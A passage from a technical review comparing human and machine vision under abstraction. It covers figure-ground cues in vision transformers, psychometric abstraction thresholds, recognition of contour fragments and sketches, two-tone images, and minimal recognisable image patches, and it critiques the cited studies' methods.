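The first term is the average over all images and positions. The positional part is the average at position $p$ over all images, minus that overall average, and the content part is the remainder. In a check on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a simple classifier could predict a patch's coordinates from the whole vector but not from the content part. In early layers, it predicted the coordinates almost perfectly for both DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. Accuracy stayed high through more layers in DINOv2, but eventually fell to about 20% in both models.

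An attention weight depends on a product of two vectors, so splitting each vector into content and position parts also splits the product into terms. One term matches content with content, such as one part of an animal with another. Another matches content with position, so what a patch draws on depends on both what is there and where it is. The content-content term was the largest in both models, but the content-position term had a larger share in DINOv2 than in the supervised model. The supervised model also lost much of the two-dimensional layout by its middle layers.

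This plausibly explains the difference in anagram scores, since a model needs both the pieces and their places to tell a wolf from an elephant. But the comparison involves only two models, which differ in their training images, patch size and use of registers as well as their training method. One test would be to subtract the positional part in DINOv2's middle layers and check whether the configural shape score falls while the model still recognizes ordinary photographs.

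### Figure and ground

To use an object's outline, a model has to distinguish it from other contours, and Baker and colleagues suspected that CNNs don't. A model that can't separate the figure (the object) from the ground (the background) treats the edge of a cat and a stripe in its fur alike. Separating figure from ground requires information about how contours are arranged, because which side of an edge belongs to the object often depends on contours some distance away.

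People tend to see convex regions, which bulge outwards, as the figure rather than the background. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in a transformer trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. They reduced its internal activity to one number per location. In natural photographs, this number was negative for objects and positive for background. In drawings with convex and concave regions side by side, it was mostly negative for the convex ones. Adding a border reversed the signs in one of three examples, so surrounding contours also had an effect. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also separated objects from background in a set of 1,495 photographs when trained the same way, so this ability isn't limited to transformers.

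To measure sensitivity to arrangement more broadly, Li and colleagues made a test called DiSRT. Each trial shows an original image and two versions with similar local patterns in a random layout, and the task is to find the odd one out. Thirty-two people completed 16,800 trials in total, seeing the images for 800 milliseconds. Most models trained on ImageNet labels did worse than people. Masked autoencoders and CLIP did better than those models, and in some cases better than people, but further training on classification weakened their sensitivity to arrangement.

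In DiSRT, the same program produces both rearranged versions of an image, and Li and colleagues stopped it after 10 steps instead of 100 to save time. A model could pick out the original because only the original lacks the program's artefacts. DiSRT also tests whether a model represents the difference between an original and two differently rearranged versions, not what it uses to name an object, so a high score doesn't contradict poor performance on Frankensteins.

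*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether vision transformers rely on texture to separate figure from ground. For 25 transformers, it trained simple classifiers on ordinary photographs to label each patch as figure or ground from the patch's vector. It then filled the object and background with random textures or colours and applied the same classifiers without retraining them. For several models, accuracy didn't fall. Most models trained to recognise labelled objects lost more accuracy, but they still did better than a guess based on where objects usually appear.

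The study then used artificial shapes to test individual cues. Most models classified regions surrounded by background as figure, often with near-perfect accuracy, and most also favoured convex regions, though less strongly. The evidence for parallel edges was mixed, and symmetry had no clear effect. These results show that the vectors contain information about figure and ground that doesn't depend on texture, but not that the models use it when naming an object.

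Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, went further and changed the components that seemed responsible. They tested BEiT, a transformer that fills in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed list of visual codes, using 10,000 pictures of dark darts on a white background. A dart is a four-sided shape with a notch, like an arrowhead. They hid the patches that cover the notch, and BEiT reliably filled them with black, which made the dart a triangle, a convex shape, rather than with white, which would have kept the notch.

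To find out why, Arnold and Gröbner calculated how much each attention head raised the scores of the black codes relative to the white ones. A head in the first layer pushed weakly but consistently towards black. Some later heads pushed towards white, and BEiT's overall preference became clear only in the last layer. When they reduced the first-layer head's output to 30% of normal, BEiT's predictions shifted towards keeping the notch.

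The edit shows that the head influences the completion, but it is less clear that the head represents convexity. In these pictures, the convex completion is always black and the concave one white, so a head that simply made black more likely would have the same effect. Repeating the experiment with white darts on a black background would distinguish the two explanations. Arnold and Gröbner also measured only how BEiT fills a gap. A classifier might use such a head differently, or not at all, to recognise an animal by its outline.

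## How much abstraction recognition survives

Unlike rearranging an animal's parts, abstraction can be done in small steps. Testers can erase a little more of a cat's outline each time and find the point at which people or a model stop recognising it. This point, the abstraction threshold, summarises performance in one number. Thresholds are hard to compare because they depend on the task as well as on who or what performs it.

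### From graded pictures to a threshold

A tester prepares pictures of many objects at several levels of abstraction, asks people or a model to name them, and plots the share of correct answers against the level $x$, such as the percentage of the outline that remains. The points often form an S-shape, from guessing at one end to a plateau at the other. The tester then fits a smooth curve called a psychometric function. A common form is

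$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

The guess rate $\gamma$ is the accuracy of someone who sees nothing useful. The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the share of errors that remain even when the picture is perfectly clear, for instance because people blink or press the wrong key. The curve therefore runs from $\gamma$ up to $1-\lambda$. It is halfway between the two at $x = \alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. Solving for the level at which accuracy equals a chosen value $p$ gives

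$$x_p = \alpha + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p-\gamma}{1-\lambda-p}$$

In a test with 12 choices, guessing is right once in 12 times, so $\gamma$ is 8.3%, and halfway between chance and perfect accuracy is $(1/12 + 1)/2$, or 54.2%. Without lapses, the logarithm is zero at this accuracy and the threshold is $\alpha$. With a lapse rate of 4%, the curve levels off at 96% and its midpoint is 52.2%, so the threshold lies slightly beyond $\alpha$.

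The number of choices makes a bigger difference. Suppose someone recognises 40% of the pictures at a certain level and guesses the rest.

| Task | Guess rate | Accuracy | Share of pictures they must recognise to score 54.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 50% | 70% | 8% |
| Twelve choices | 8.3% | 45% | 50% |
| Open naming | About 0 | 40% | 54% |

In a two-choice test, a criterion of 54.2% would put the threshold at a point where people recognised almost nothing, because guessing alone gives 50%. Using the halfway point between chance and a perfect score for each task (75% for two choices) corrects for guessing, but a short list also helps people recognise the object. For example, a long curve is easy to name if a banana is the only long, curved thing on the list.

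Thresholds also shift with viewing time and with what people have seen before. A longer look gives them time to try different interpretations, and someone who has just seen the complete cat can recognise it from much less. A standard network processes each picture in one pass, so viewing time has no direct equivalent, and its prior exposure is its entire training set. Human and model thresholds are comparable only if people and the model get the same pictures, the same answer choices and similar preparation. Even if their thresholds are equal, they may fail on different pictures, so error consistency is needed to measure whether they make the same mistakes.

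### Recognising objects from contour fragments

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest graded comparison so far. Contour integration is the ability to join separate pieces of an outline into a continuous shape. A program placed small elements along the contours in photographs of everyday objects without backgrounds. The elements were either short line segments that followed the contour or round spots, called phosphenes, that had no direction. The largest number of elements that fitted without overlapping counted as 100%, and there were nine levels down to 12%.

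The 12 categories included bananas, boots, pans and sewing machines, with four objects in each. Fifty people took part; half saw segments and half saw spots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask for another 200, and then people chose one of the 12 categories. They saw the sparsest pictures first and the unbroken contours and colour photographs last, so they couldn't recognise a sparse picture from having already seen the complete object.

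However, people saw the same objects repeatedly and may have improved with practice. To check this, Lonnqvist and colleagues tested ten more people on only the 100% fragments, the unbroken contours and the photographs. The new group did about as well on the fragments as the main group, but with five people for each kind of fragment, the test could detect only a large practice effect.

The study fitted straight lines to accuracy against the natural logarithm of the percentage of elements. The table shows these lines and the accuracies they imply.

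| | Fitted accuracy | 12% of elements | 35% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $0.29\ln x - 0.51$ | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks, classifier fitted to fragments | $0.09\ln x + 0.03$ | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Networks, no extra training | $0.04\ln x - 0.03$ | 7% | 11% | 15% |

The line for people reaches 54.2% accuracy at about 38% of the elements. The line for networks with a fitted classifier would reach it at 294%, nearly three times as many elements as fit on the contours. The average network therefore has no threshold within the tested range, and a tester can report only "above 100%". The lines also lack the floor and ceiling of a psychometric function, so the line for people predicts negative accuracy below about 6% of the elements.

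The two rows for networks come from different tests. In the last row, the networks used their existing ImageNet categories, translated into the 12 categories. For the middle row, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each network's second-to-last layer, using 120 other pictures of the same 12 categories at each level of fragmentation. People had practised only on other categories, which may be why the networks did slightly better than people at 12%.

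Individual networks varied widely. The best network with a fitted classifier averaged 55% across all conditions, including contours and photographs, compared with 59% for the average person. GPT-4o, the only chat assistant in the study, came close to human accuracy without a fitted classifier. It received the same instructions as people and could refer back to a few earlier messages. Since this was a version from May 2024, the poor average of over 1,000 networks is weak evidence of what current assistants can do.

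In a later conference abstract, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same experiment, with 50 people and 1,038 networks. They conclude that all the networks performed far below people on fragments, but they don't mention GPT-4o. Their conclusion may hold for the networks they counted, but not for every model in the 2025 paper.

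### Do larger training sets teach contour integration?

People recognised objects more easily from segments than from spots. The effect size was 1.96, so the gap was about twice the typical spread between individuals. Networks also did better with segments. Their effect size was 1.55 with a fitted classifier and 0.84 without one. Lonnqvist and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between segments and spots the integration bias. A network that scores 60% with segments and 50% with spots has a bias of 10 percentage points.

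The size of the training set predicted accuracy on fragments much better than the network's design did. Across 1,038 networks, 514 of them trained by the researchers, accuracy correlated at 0.81 with the number of training images and at 0.33 with the amount of computation per image. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, CNNs averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%. The integration bias also grew with the training set, with a correlation of 0.59, and networks with a larger bias were more accurate on fragments. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration underlies human-like recognition and that networks can learn it from enough data.

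The correlations alone don't establish this. A network that guesses on both kinds of fragments has an integration bias near zero however it uses direction, and better accuracy on segments automatically raises both its bias and its average accuracy. The training sets, which ranged from about 500 images to 5 billion, also differed in more than size. The very large ones came mostly from the web, which probably contains many drawings, diagrams and dotted lines. Herzog and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 abstract, saying that contour integration in networks seems independent of overall ability to recognise objects, although the 2025 paper reported a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and ImageNet accuracy in 50 networks.

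An experiment that changes the training images provides stronger evidence. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) continued training a masked autoencoder on 100,000 photographs or on versions of them that disrupted the objects' form but kept much of the texture. They then hid the gaps between the corners of figures such as squares and had the network fill them in. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the completed edges and the expected contours was 0.52 after training on photographs and 0.26 after training on the disrupted versions. Coherent objects in the training images therefore help a network complete contours, though the test didn't involve naming objects.

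Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet together with fragmented copies of its photographs. The networks got better at fragments and slightly worse at colour photographs. Their shape bias on cue-conflict images was higher than that of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. Adding unbroken contours instead of fragments had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come just from training on pictures without colour or texture.

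However, networks trained with directionless spots also developed a high shape bias, so the direction of the fragments can't be essential. The ratio may have risen partly because the networks named fewer textures, since they lost some accuracy on photographs.

### Sketches drawn against the clock

People, rather than a program, decided what to leave out of the SEVA sketches. Mukherjee and colleagues showed 5,563 people photographs of objects from 128 categories and gave each person one of the four time limits for every drawing. People with less time used fewer strokes.

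In a second experiment, 1,709 people identified 8,192 of the sketches. They could type up to five guesses for each sketch, but the program accepted only names from a list of 1,854 objects.

| Time to draw | Correct answers | Entropy of the answers | Preference for related names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
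| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

The entropy measures how much the answers vary, and it is zero when everyone gives the same name, right or wrong. The last column would be about 0.5 if people chose names regardless of meaning, and it approaches 1 as they favour names related to the right one. People who saw a lion drawn in 4 seconds rarely named it correctly, but they were more likely to suggest another animal than a random object.

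With 1,854 names, the guess rate is 0.05%, so the halfway point is almost exactly 50%. Accuracy was well below that at every time limit. The scoring probably understates how well people did, because accuracy is the correct name's share of all the answers, apparently including extra guesses. For a sketch of a lion, someone who typed "lion" and then added "tiger" and "dog" would add one correct answer and two wrong ones. The list may also contain several names that fit the same sketch.

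Mukherjee and colleagues gave 17 vision models a different task. For each model, they trained a classifier on the output of one of its last layers, using some of the sketches, and tested it on the rest. The training sketches covered only 128 categories, so each classifier chose among 128 names, whereas people chose among 1,854 without any practice on sketches. Plotting model and human accuracy against drawing time would therefore not show whether models or people tolerate more abstraction.

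The researchers acknowledged this and compared patterns instead. They checked whether a model succeeded on the kinds of sketch that people recognised, such as lions drawn in 8 seconds, and whether its answers varied most where people's did. All three measures showed some agreement between models and people, but even the best models were well below the noise ceiling. Models that matched people's pattern of accuracy also tended to match people's uncertainty. Among the models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, CLIP was one of the best on both accuracy and agreement with people.

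### CLIPasso

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested sketches by CLIPasso, a program that starts with a fixed number of curves and adjusts them until CLIP's internal responses to the drawing resemble its responses to a photograph. They had it use 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes to draw the same 2,048 photographs that people had drawn, and asked another group of 1,481 people to name what it had drawn.

People recognised CLIPasso's sketches about as often as human sketches at the corresponding level. The researchers also compared the names people gave to the two sets of sketches, using a distance that is zero when every name is equally common in both. This distance grew as the sketches became sparser. A drawing with 32 strokes can include most of an object's features, but one with four strokes must omit nearly all of them, and CLIPasso's choices of what to keep apparently suggested different objects to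 viewers than people's choices did.

CLIPasso may therefore give a rough indication of which features matter most to CLIP. It can fail to find the four curves that would work best for CLIP, and four strokes are not equivalent to four seconds of drawing. A person can draw one long stroke around a whole cat, while each of CLIPasso's strokes is a single simple curve.

### Photographs rebuilt from geometric shapes

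Line drawings leave out colour and surface detail. *An Exploratory Study on Abstract Images and Visual Representations Learned from Them* (Li and Jiao, 2025) kept colour and varied the amount of detail. Its image collection, HAID, was made with Primitive, a tool that rebuilds a photograph by adding one shape at a time to a canvas. At each step, the tool tries random shapes, makes repeated small changes to them, and keeps the one that brings the canvas closest to the photograph, pixel by pixel. It stops at a set number of shapes, between 10 and 1,000.

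Because the tool compares pixels, it does not favour the object over the background. The first shapes tend to cover large areas, so a small cat on a big sofa may disappear while the sofa remains. The level of abstraction therefore applies to the whole picture, and the objects in two pictures rebuilt from 50 shapes each may keep very different amounts of detail.

Li and Jiao trained a separate network at each level on images from 100 categories, then tested it on other images at the same level. MobileNetV2 is a small CNN designed for devices with limited computing power.

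| Number of shapes | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| 30 | 43.8% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| 100 | 57.1% | 50.8% |
| 500 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| 1,000 | 68.6% | 61.5% |
| Original photographs | 72.1% | 64.4% |

ResNet-50 looks more tolerant of abstraction than MobileNetV2 only when both must reach the same accuracy, and the large difference comes mainly from their overall accuracy. With 100 categories, the midpoint between chance and perfect accuracy is 50.5%, which ResNet-50 reaches with about 50 shapes and MobileNetV2 with about 100. But neither network is close to perfect on the original photographs, so the threshold can instead be set midway between chance and each network's own accuracy on photographs. That midpoint is 36.6% for ResNet-50, which reaches it with about 17 shapes, and 32.7% for MobileNetV2, which reaches it with about 15 (both shape counts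 are estimated by interpolation).

Reducing each image to 30 shapes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy about as much as keeping the original photographs but training on only a fifth of them, which gave 42.7%.

In another test, Li and Jiao used a small four-layer network and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Accuracy was 60.0% with 10 shapes and 72.1% with the originals, a much smaller loss than before. They take this as evidence that fine detail explains most of the loss on larger photographs, since tiny ones have little detail to lose. This is plausible, but the loss may also be smaller because telling ten categories apart requires less information than telling 100 apart.

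In the human study, twelve people saw 36 images, made up of six original photographs and six images at each of five levels from 30 to 1,000 shapes. They rated how confident they were of recognising the object, from 1 to 5, but didn't have to name it. The mean rating rose from 2.0 with 30 shapes to 3.5 with 100, 4.6 with 500 and 5.0 for the original photographs. For images with several objects or cluttered backgrounds, the rating fell from 1.8 with 30 shapes to 1.5 with 50, but each of these figures is based on just three images. People can be confident and wrong, so the ratings don't show how many shapes they needed to recognise an object, or whether they needed more or fewer than the networks.

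### Two-tone images and prior knowledge

People who can't make out the object in a two-tone, or Mooney, image can see it in the same picture once they know what it is. These images are made by blurring a photograph and reducing it to black and white, which makes the edges of objects and shadows look alike. A viewer who knows that the picture shows a cat can work out which edges belong to the cat and ignore the rest.

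Reining and colleagues used this effect to design pictures that people would fail to recognise at first. Their program tries many combinations of blur and brightness cut-off and measures how far the edges in the two-tone image are from those in the photograph. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of edge pixels, the measure is

$$L = \frac{d(A,B) + d(B,A)}{2}, \qquad d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\lVert a-b\rVert$$

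where $d(A,B)$ is the average distance from a pixel in $A$ to the nearest pixel in $B$. A small $L$ keeps the original edges, and a large $L$ disrupts them. When the program maximises $L$, a penalty stops it from choosing a picture that is nearly all black or all white.

Thirty students saw two-tone versions of 54 photographs of objects, scenes and faces for 1.5 seconds each and typed what they saw. They then watched each two-tone image fade into its photograph and back, and took the test again. Each answer's score was its closeness in meaning to the correct label, measured with a language model's word vectors. For a waterfall, "plants" scored 0.35, "river" 0.57 and "waterfall" 1.

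Scores rose after people had seen the photographs, whichever method had produced the two-tone images, and rose most for the images with disrupted edges. Even then, people did worse on these than they had on the other images before seeing any photographs, so prior knowledge only partly made up for the lost edges.

The improvement may not be entirely visual. People had seen each two-tone image paired with its photograph, so they could have remembered that a certain pattern of blotches went with a waterfall. A control group that read the objects' names but never saw the photographs would help separate knowing what a picture shows from remembering the pair.

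Reining and colleagues tested only people, so their results don't provide a threshold for models. They mention that some CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out automated programs, rely on two-tone images. Their use reflects an expectation that programs find such images harder than people do, but it doesn't measure how any current model performs.

A fair test would also have to give the model prior knowledge. An ordinary classifier processes each picture separately, so showing it the photograph first can't help unless the tester retrains it. A vision-language model can receive the photograph and the two-tone image in one conversation, so the tester could compare its answers with and without the photograph, with a photograph of a different object as a control.

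### Where a network loses a drawing

A threshold shows how much abstraction a network tolerates but not what goes wrong inside it. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) studied what goes wrong in VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet. A professional artist turned photographs of 42 objects into line drawings, which kept the contours, and sketches, which simplified the contours further and distorted some proportions.

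| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 79% | 14% | 2% |

There were 42 pictures of each kind, so 2% means the network recognised one sketch. The 480 people who took part online named the objects in their own words. They were right 90% of the time, far above the 20% for the 32-second sketches in SEVA, although both studies asked for names rather than offering a few choices. The difference probably reflects the artist's skill and the more generous scoring, since each person gave one answer per picture and synonyms counted as correct.

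To find out where the network lost the objects, Singer and colleagues compared its internal responses to the three kinds of picture. For each layer, they calculated how different the responses to every pair of photographs were:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - r(a_i, a_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the layer's response to object $i$ and $r$ is the correlation between two responses. They computed this value for all 861 pairs of the 42 objects, once with photographs and once with drawings, and then correlated the two lists. A high correlation means that objects that produce similar responses as photographs also do so as drawings. The photograph and the drawing of a cat don't have to produce the same response.

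VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the grid of responses, and then three layers that produce the category scores. The correlation between photographs and drawings rose up to the fourth pooling layer and fell sharply afterwards. The correlation between photographs and sketches followed the same pattern at lower values and was close to zero by the second-to-last layer. Drawings and sketches remained similar throughout.

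In a VGG-16 with random weights, similarity rose in much the same way but did not fall later. The network's structure therefore accounts for part of the early similarity, and training on photographs causes the later loss.

VGG-16's late layers keep some information about drawn objects, but in a different form from the one they use for photographs. Singer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell natural objects from manufactured ones by the responses in a single layer. In the late layers, it performed above chance for photographs, drawings and sketches. A classifier trained only on drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained only on photographs worked on neither.

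Different training restored much of the lost accuracy for drawings. A VGG-16 trained on stylised images recognised 50% of the drawings and still recognised 79% of the photographs. Singer and colleagues also retrained the ordinary network on about 51,000 drawings from the web, leaving its first four blocks unchanged. The network then recognised drawings about as well as photographs, so the features the early blocks had learned from photographs were good enough for drawings. Sketches remained difficult for both networks.

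### Missing cues and unfamiliar styles

When a network needs much more detail than people do, the cause may again be a missing cue or an unfamiliar style. Training on examples in the new style should solve the problem if it is only unfamiliarity, but it won't help if the picture no longer contains anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Retraining VGG-16's late layers was enough to correct most of its errors on drawings, which suggests that the unfamiliar style caused them. Neither unfamiliar style nor missing information explains the errors on sketches as neatly. People named 90% of the sketches, so the sketches can't lack the necessary information. In *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, a shorter, earlier version of the work, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) suggest that the network may lack a way to represent global shape,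 but also that retraining on sparser sketches might have helped.

Successful retraining doesn't settle what the original network relied on either because, as with ROAR, the retrained network may have learned to use a different cue. Li and Jiao trained their networks on images made of shapes, so the 50% accuracy with 50 shapes shows how much information those images contain, not how well a network trained on photographs would recognize objects in them.

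Li and Jiao gave the same images to DINOv2 without retraining it. On a two-dimensional map of its responses, images made of 10 or 30 shapes lay far from the photographs, while those made of 500 or 1,000 shapes largely overlapped them. But images with fewer shapes have both less detail and a stranger style, so the map can't separate the two effects.

Contour fragments make it easier to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of missing colour and texture, because there is a complete version in nearly the same style. Lonnqvist and colleagues report that most of the existing networks they tested recognised unbroken contours about as well as colour photographs. For these networks, missing colour and texture can't have been the main obstacle, and their difficulty began when the contours were fragmented. Herzog and colleagues add that some networks already had difficulty with unbroken contours,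 so a high threshold for those networks may have little to do with fragmentation.

Fitting a classifier to the fragments raised the networks' average accuracy from 15% to 44% at the fullest level, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to people. That part of the gap arose because the networks' original categories made poor use of information available in the second-to-last layer. The rest could be due to missing cues or to earlier layers that respond poorly to broken lines. Changing the background from black to red made no difference in a small group of networks, so the black background doesn't explain the gap.

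A threshold is easier to interpret when testers also report accuracy on complete pictures in the new style. Suppose a model correctly names 95% of photographs, 40% of complete line drawings and 30% of drawings with half their lines removed. Its accuracy falls 55 percentage points from photographs to complete drawings, but only 10 more when half the lines are removed. Reporting only the 30% would make the model look sensitive to missing lines, when most of its difficulty is with line drawings in general.

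The same question applies to GPT-4o's good result on fragments. The test pictures weren't public at the time, so the model can't have memorised them, but it may have learned from many other dotted or broken drawings. Testers could check this with a new kind of fragment, such as tiny crosses or letters along the contour. If the model's threshold stayed close to people's on these too, familiarity with dotted drawings would be unlikely to explain the result.

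## The smallest evidence that is enough for people and for models

An abstraction threshold averages over many pictures, so it doesn't show which part of a particular picture people or a model need. To find that part, testers can gradually shrink or blur the visible area of one photograph until recognition fails. What was visible just before the failure was barely enough for recognition. Early comparisons of this kind suggested that people use visual features that networks lack, but later studies found that the result depends on who chose the patches.

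### Shrinking a patch until people can't name it

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, searched for what they call minimal recognisable configurations, or MIRCs. They started with ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object, according to the Weizmann Institute's web page *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project*.

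1. Show a patch of the photograph to a group of people and ask what the object is.
2. If at least half of them name it, make five reduced versions of the patch by cropping it or lowering its resolution.
3. Show each reduced version to new people, and continue with any that they recognise.
4. If people recognise a patch but none of its five reduced versions, the patch is a MIRC.

Nobody saw more than one patch from the same photograph, so earlier patches couldn't help anyone recognize later ones. The search therefore took about 14,000 people, who saw 3,553 patches between them. They saw each patch enlarged to 100 by 100 pixels and could look for as long as they liked.

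Recognition usually fell sharply at the last step, from a MIRC to the worst of its reduced versions. The share of people who named the object dropped by 57 percentage points on average. Part of this drop comes from the method, which requires recognition of at least 50% for the MIRC and less than 50% for its reduced versions, and then picks the worst of the five. But the definition doesn't require a large drop, since a fall from 51% to 49% would satisfy it. Chance can't explain the size of the drop either. If everyone saw one patch from each photograph, about 39 people judged each patch, so the standard error of a recognition rate is only around 8 points.

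A MIRC is useful for finding out which features people depend on because it contains no redundant evidence. The complete photograph has so much that losing one feature hardly affects recognition.

Ullman and colleagues then gave the same patches to five computer models, one of them a deep CNN. They measured the recognition gap, the difference in recognition between a MIRC and a similar but unrecognisable version. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that the gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. The human figure is higher than the 57 points above, apparently because the comparison used a different selection of pairs. The models were also worse than people at recognising the MIRCs. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition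 and missing from the models. They suspected that the brain first forms a rough guess, such as "horse", and then checks the patch for the details a horse should have.

### Naming the parts of a minimal patch

People who recognise a MIRC can usually also say what is in it. Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, report that people consistently identified an average of eight elements per MIRC, such as an ear or the knot of a tie. Some elements are tiny, such as a horse's eye that may take up only one or two pixels.

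To find which details mattered, Ben-Yosef and colleagues compared each MIRC with its unrecognisable version and looked for what was missing. One pair differed by a stretch of contour, and another by the join between two contours at a sharp bend. They then edited some MIRCs to remove one detail at a time. They recoloured up to four pixels to match their neighbours, which removed the dark point of a horse's eye, and redrew a bicycle as a sketch with less straight tubes. Many of these edits significantly reduced the share of people who recognised the object, so the altered details are human-salient cues. Several are relations between contours rather than parts.

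Ben-Yosef and colleagues also wrote a program that labels the parts of a MIRC. They scored it by how much its labels overlapped with people's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The program scored 0.48 when it used only the positions and local appearance of the parts, and 0.62 when it used a larger set of relations, such as whether two contours are parallel or one continues the other. Different people's labels overlapped by 0.78, which is the noise ceiling. The improvement shows that these relations are useful for labeling the parts, but the edited patches are better evidence that people use them.

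### Letting the model choose its own patches

The original comparison used only patches at the limit of what people could recognise, and a model's limit may be different. A model that recognises both versions of a patch, or neither, will have a recognition gap close to zero, even if its accuracy drops just as sharply a few steps earlier or later.

Funke and colleagues tested this by repeating the search with a model instead of people. They used BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from squares of 33 pixels, because it can process very small crops. Their program started with the whole photograph, tried cropping it and lowering its resolution, and continued from the version with the highest probability for the correct category. It stopped when every further reduction brought the probability below 0.5. The recognition gap, measured as the drop in probability from the last recognized version to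 the best of its reduced versions, averaged 0.99 on the photographs from the original study and was also large on ImageNet photographs. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The human study had measured the drop to the worst reduced version, so using the best one can't have inflated the model's gap.

The network's 0.99 doesn't mean that its drop is sharper than the human one, because the human gap is a difference between shares of people, while the network's is a difference between probabilities from a single network, which softmax can push very close to 0 or 1. If there were only two categories, dividing all the network's scores by four would leave every answer the same but reduce the drop for the glasses from 0.9997 to about 0.80. The experiment does show that a network can have a sharp drop at its own limit, which refutes the claim that only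 people have one.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, reached a similar result with networks designed for the purpose. They used greyscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories and trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes. Each network divides the photograph into overlapping patches, scores every patch for every category, and chooses the category with the highest score in any patch. The network thus learns to find the most informative patch without anyone marking where it is.

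They then looked for computational MIRCs, patches that a network recognises with a confidence above 0.5 although it fails on all nine patches inside them that are two pixels smaller. Each photograph contained about 21 of these on average, not counting near-duplicates shifted by a pixel, compared with about 15 MIRCs per photograph in the human study. Confidence fell by 0.64 on average from a computational MIRC to whichever of the nine smaller patches had the highest confidence. Each patch size had its own network, so part of the drop in any one photograph may reflect differences between two networks.

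Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also tested their networks on human MIRCs, using the photographs of an airplane and a bird from the original study. Reducing these MIRCs lowered the networks' confidence by only 0.11 on average and 0.3 at most. They explain that their networks choose among only ten categories, so a small hint is enough, while people had to pick out the object from everything they know. Both a human MIRC and its reduced version therefore contain more than the networks need.

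| Who chose the patches | Who had to recognise them | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| People | Five models from 2016 or earlier | 0.14 |
| People (airplane and bird only) | Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's networks | 0.11 |
| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 |
| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's networks | The same networks | 0.64 |

The drop is large whenever the observer that chose the patches also had to recognise them, and small when a model had to recognise patches chosen by people or the reverse. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, had three CNNs classify every possible square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They looked for fragile regions, where moving the region by one pixel or shrinking it by two changes whether the network is right, even though people can hardly tell the two versions apart. For ResNet, almost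 8% of regions with sides a fifth as long as the photograph's shorter side were fragile to at least one way of shrinking them, as were almost 2% of regions with sides four fifths as long.

A region can be fragile without a large loss of confidence. Srivastava and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five, so the label may only have dropped from fifth place to sixth. They also counted changes from wrong to right, which were about as common.

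Funke and colleagues use these fragile regions to show the flaw in the original argument. If networks' small gap on patches chosen by people means that networks lack something critical for recognition, then people's small gap on patches chosen by networks means that people lack it too, which is absurd. They advise making the conditions for people and models as similar as possible. For minimal patches, that means choosing some at the limit of what people can recognize and some at the limit of what networks can, then testing both on all of them. Any remaining difference would be in which details each depends on, which is still interesting.

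The averages also hide how sharply confidence drops on individual photographs. In Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's experiment, confidence fell by more than 0.5 in at least one step for 3,492 of 5,000 photographs. Accuracy over all the photographs still declined smoothly as the patches shrank, because the sharp drops came at different patch sizes in different photographs. The smooth curves in studies of abstraction thresholds may likewise be averages of many sudden failures.

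### The same test on video

Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, extended the search to actions. They compared more than 3,000 people with Side4Video, a video model from 2023, using 36 short first-person videos of kitchen tasks such as pouring or cutting.

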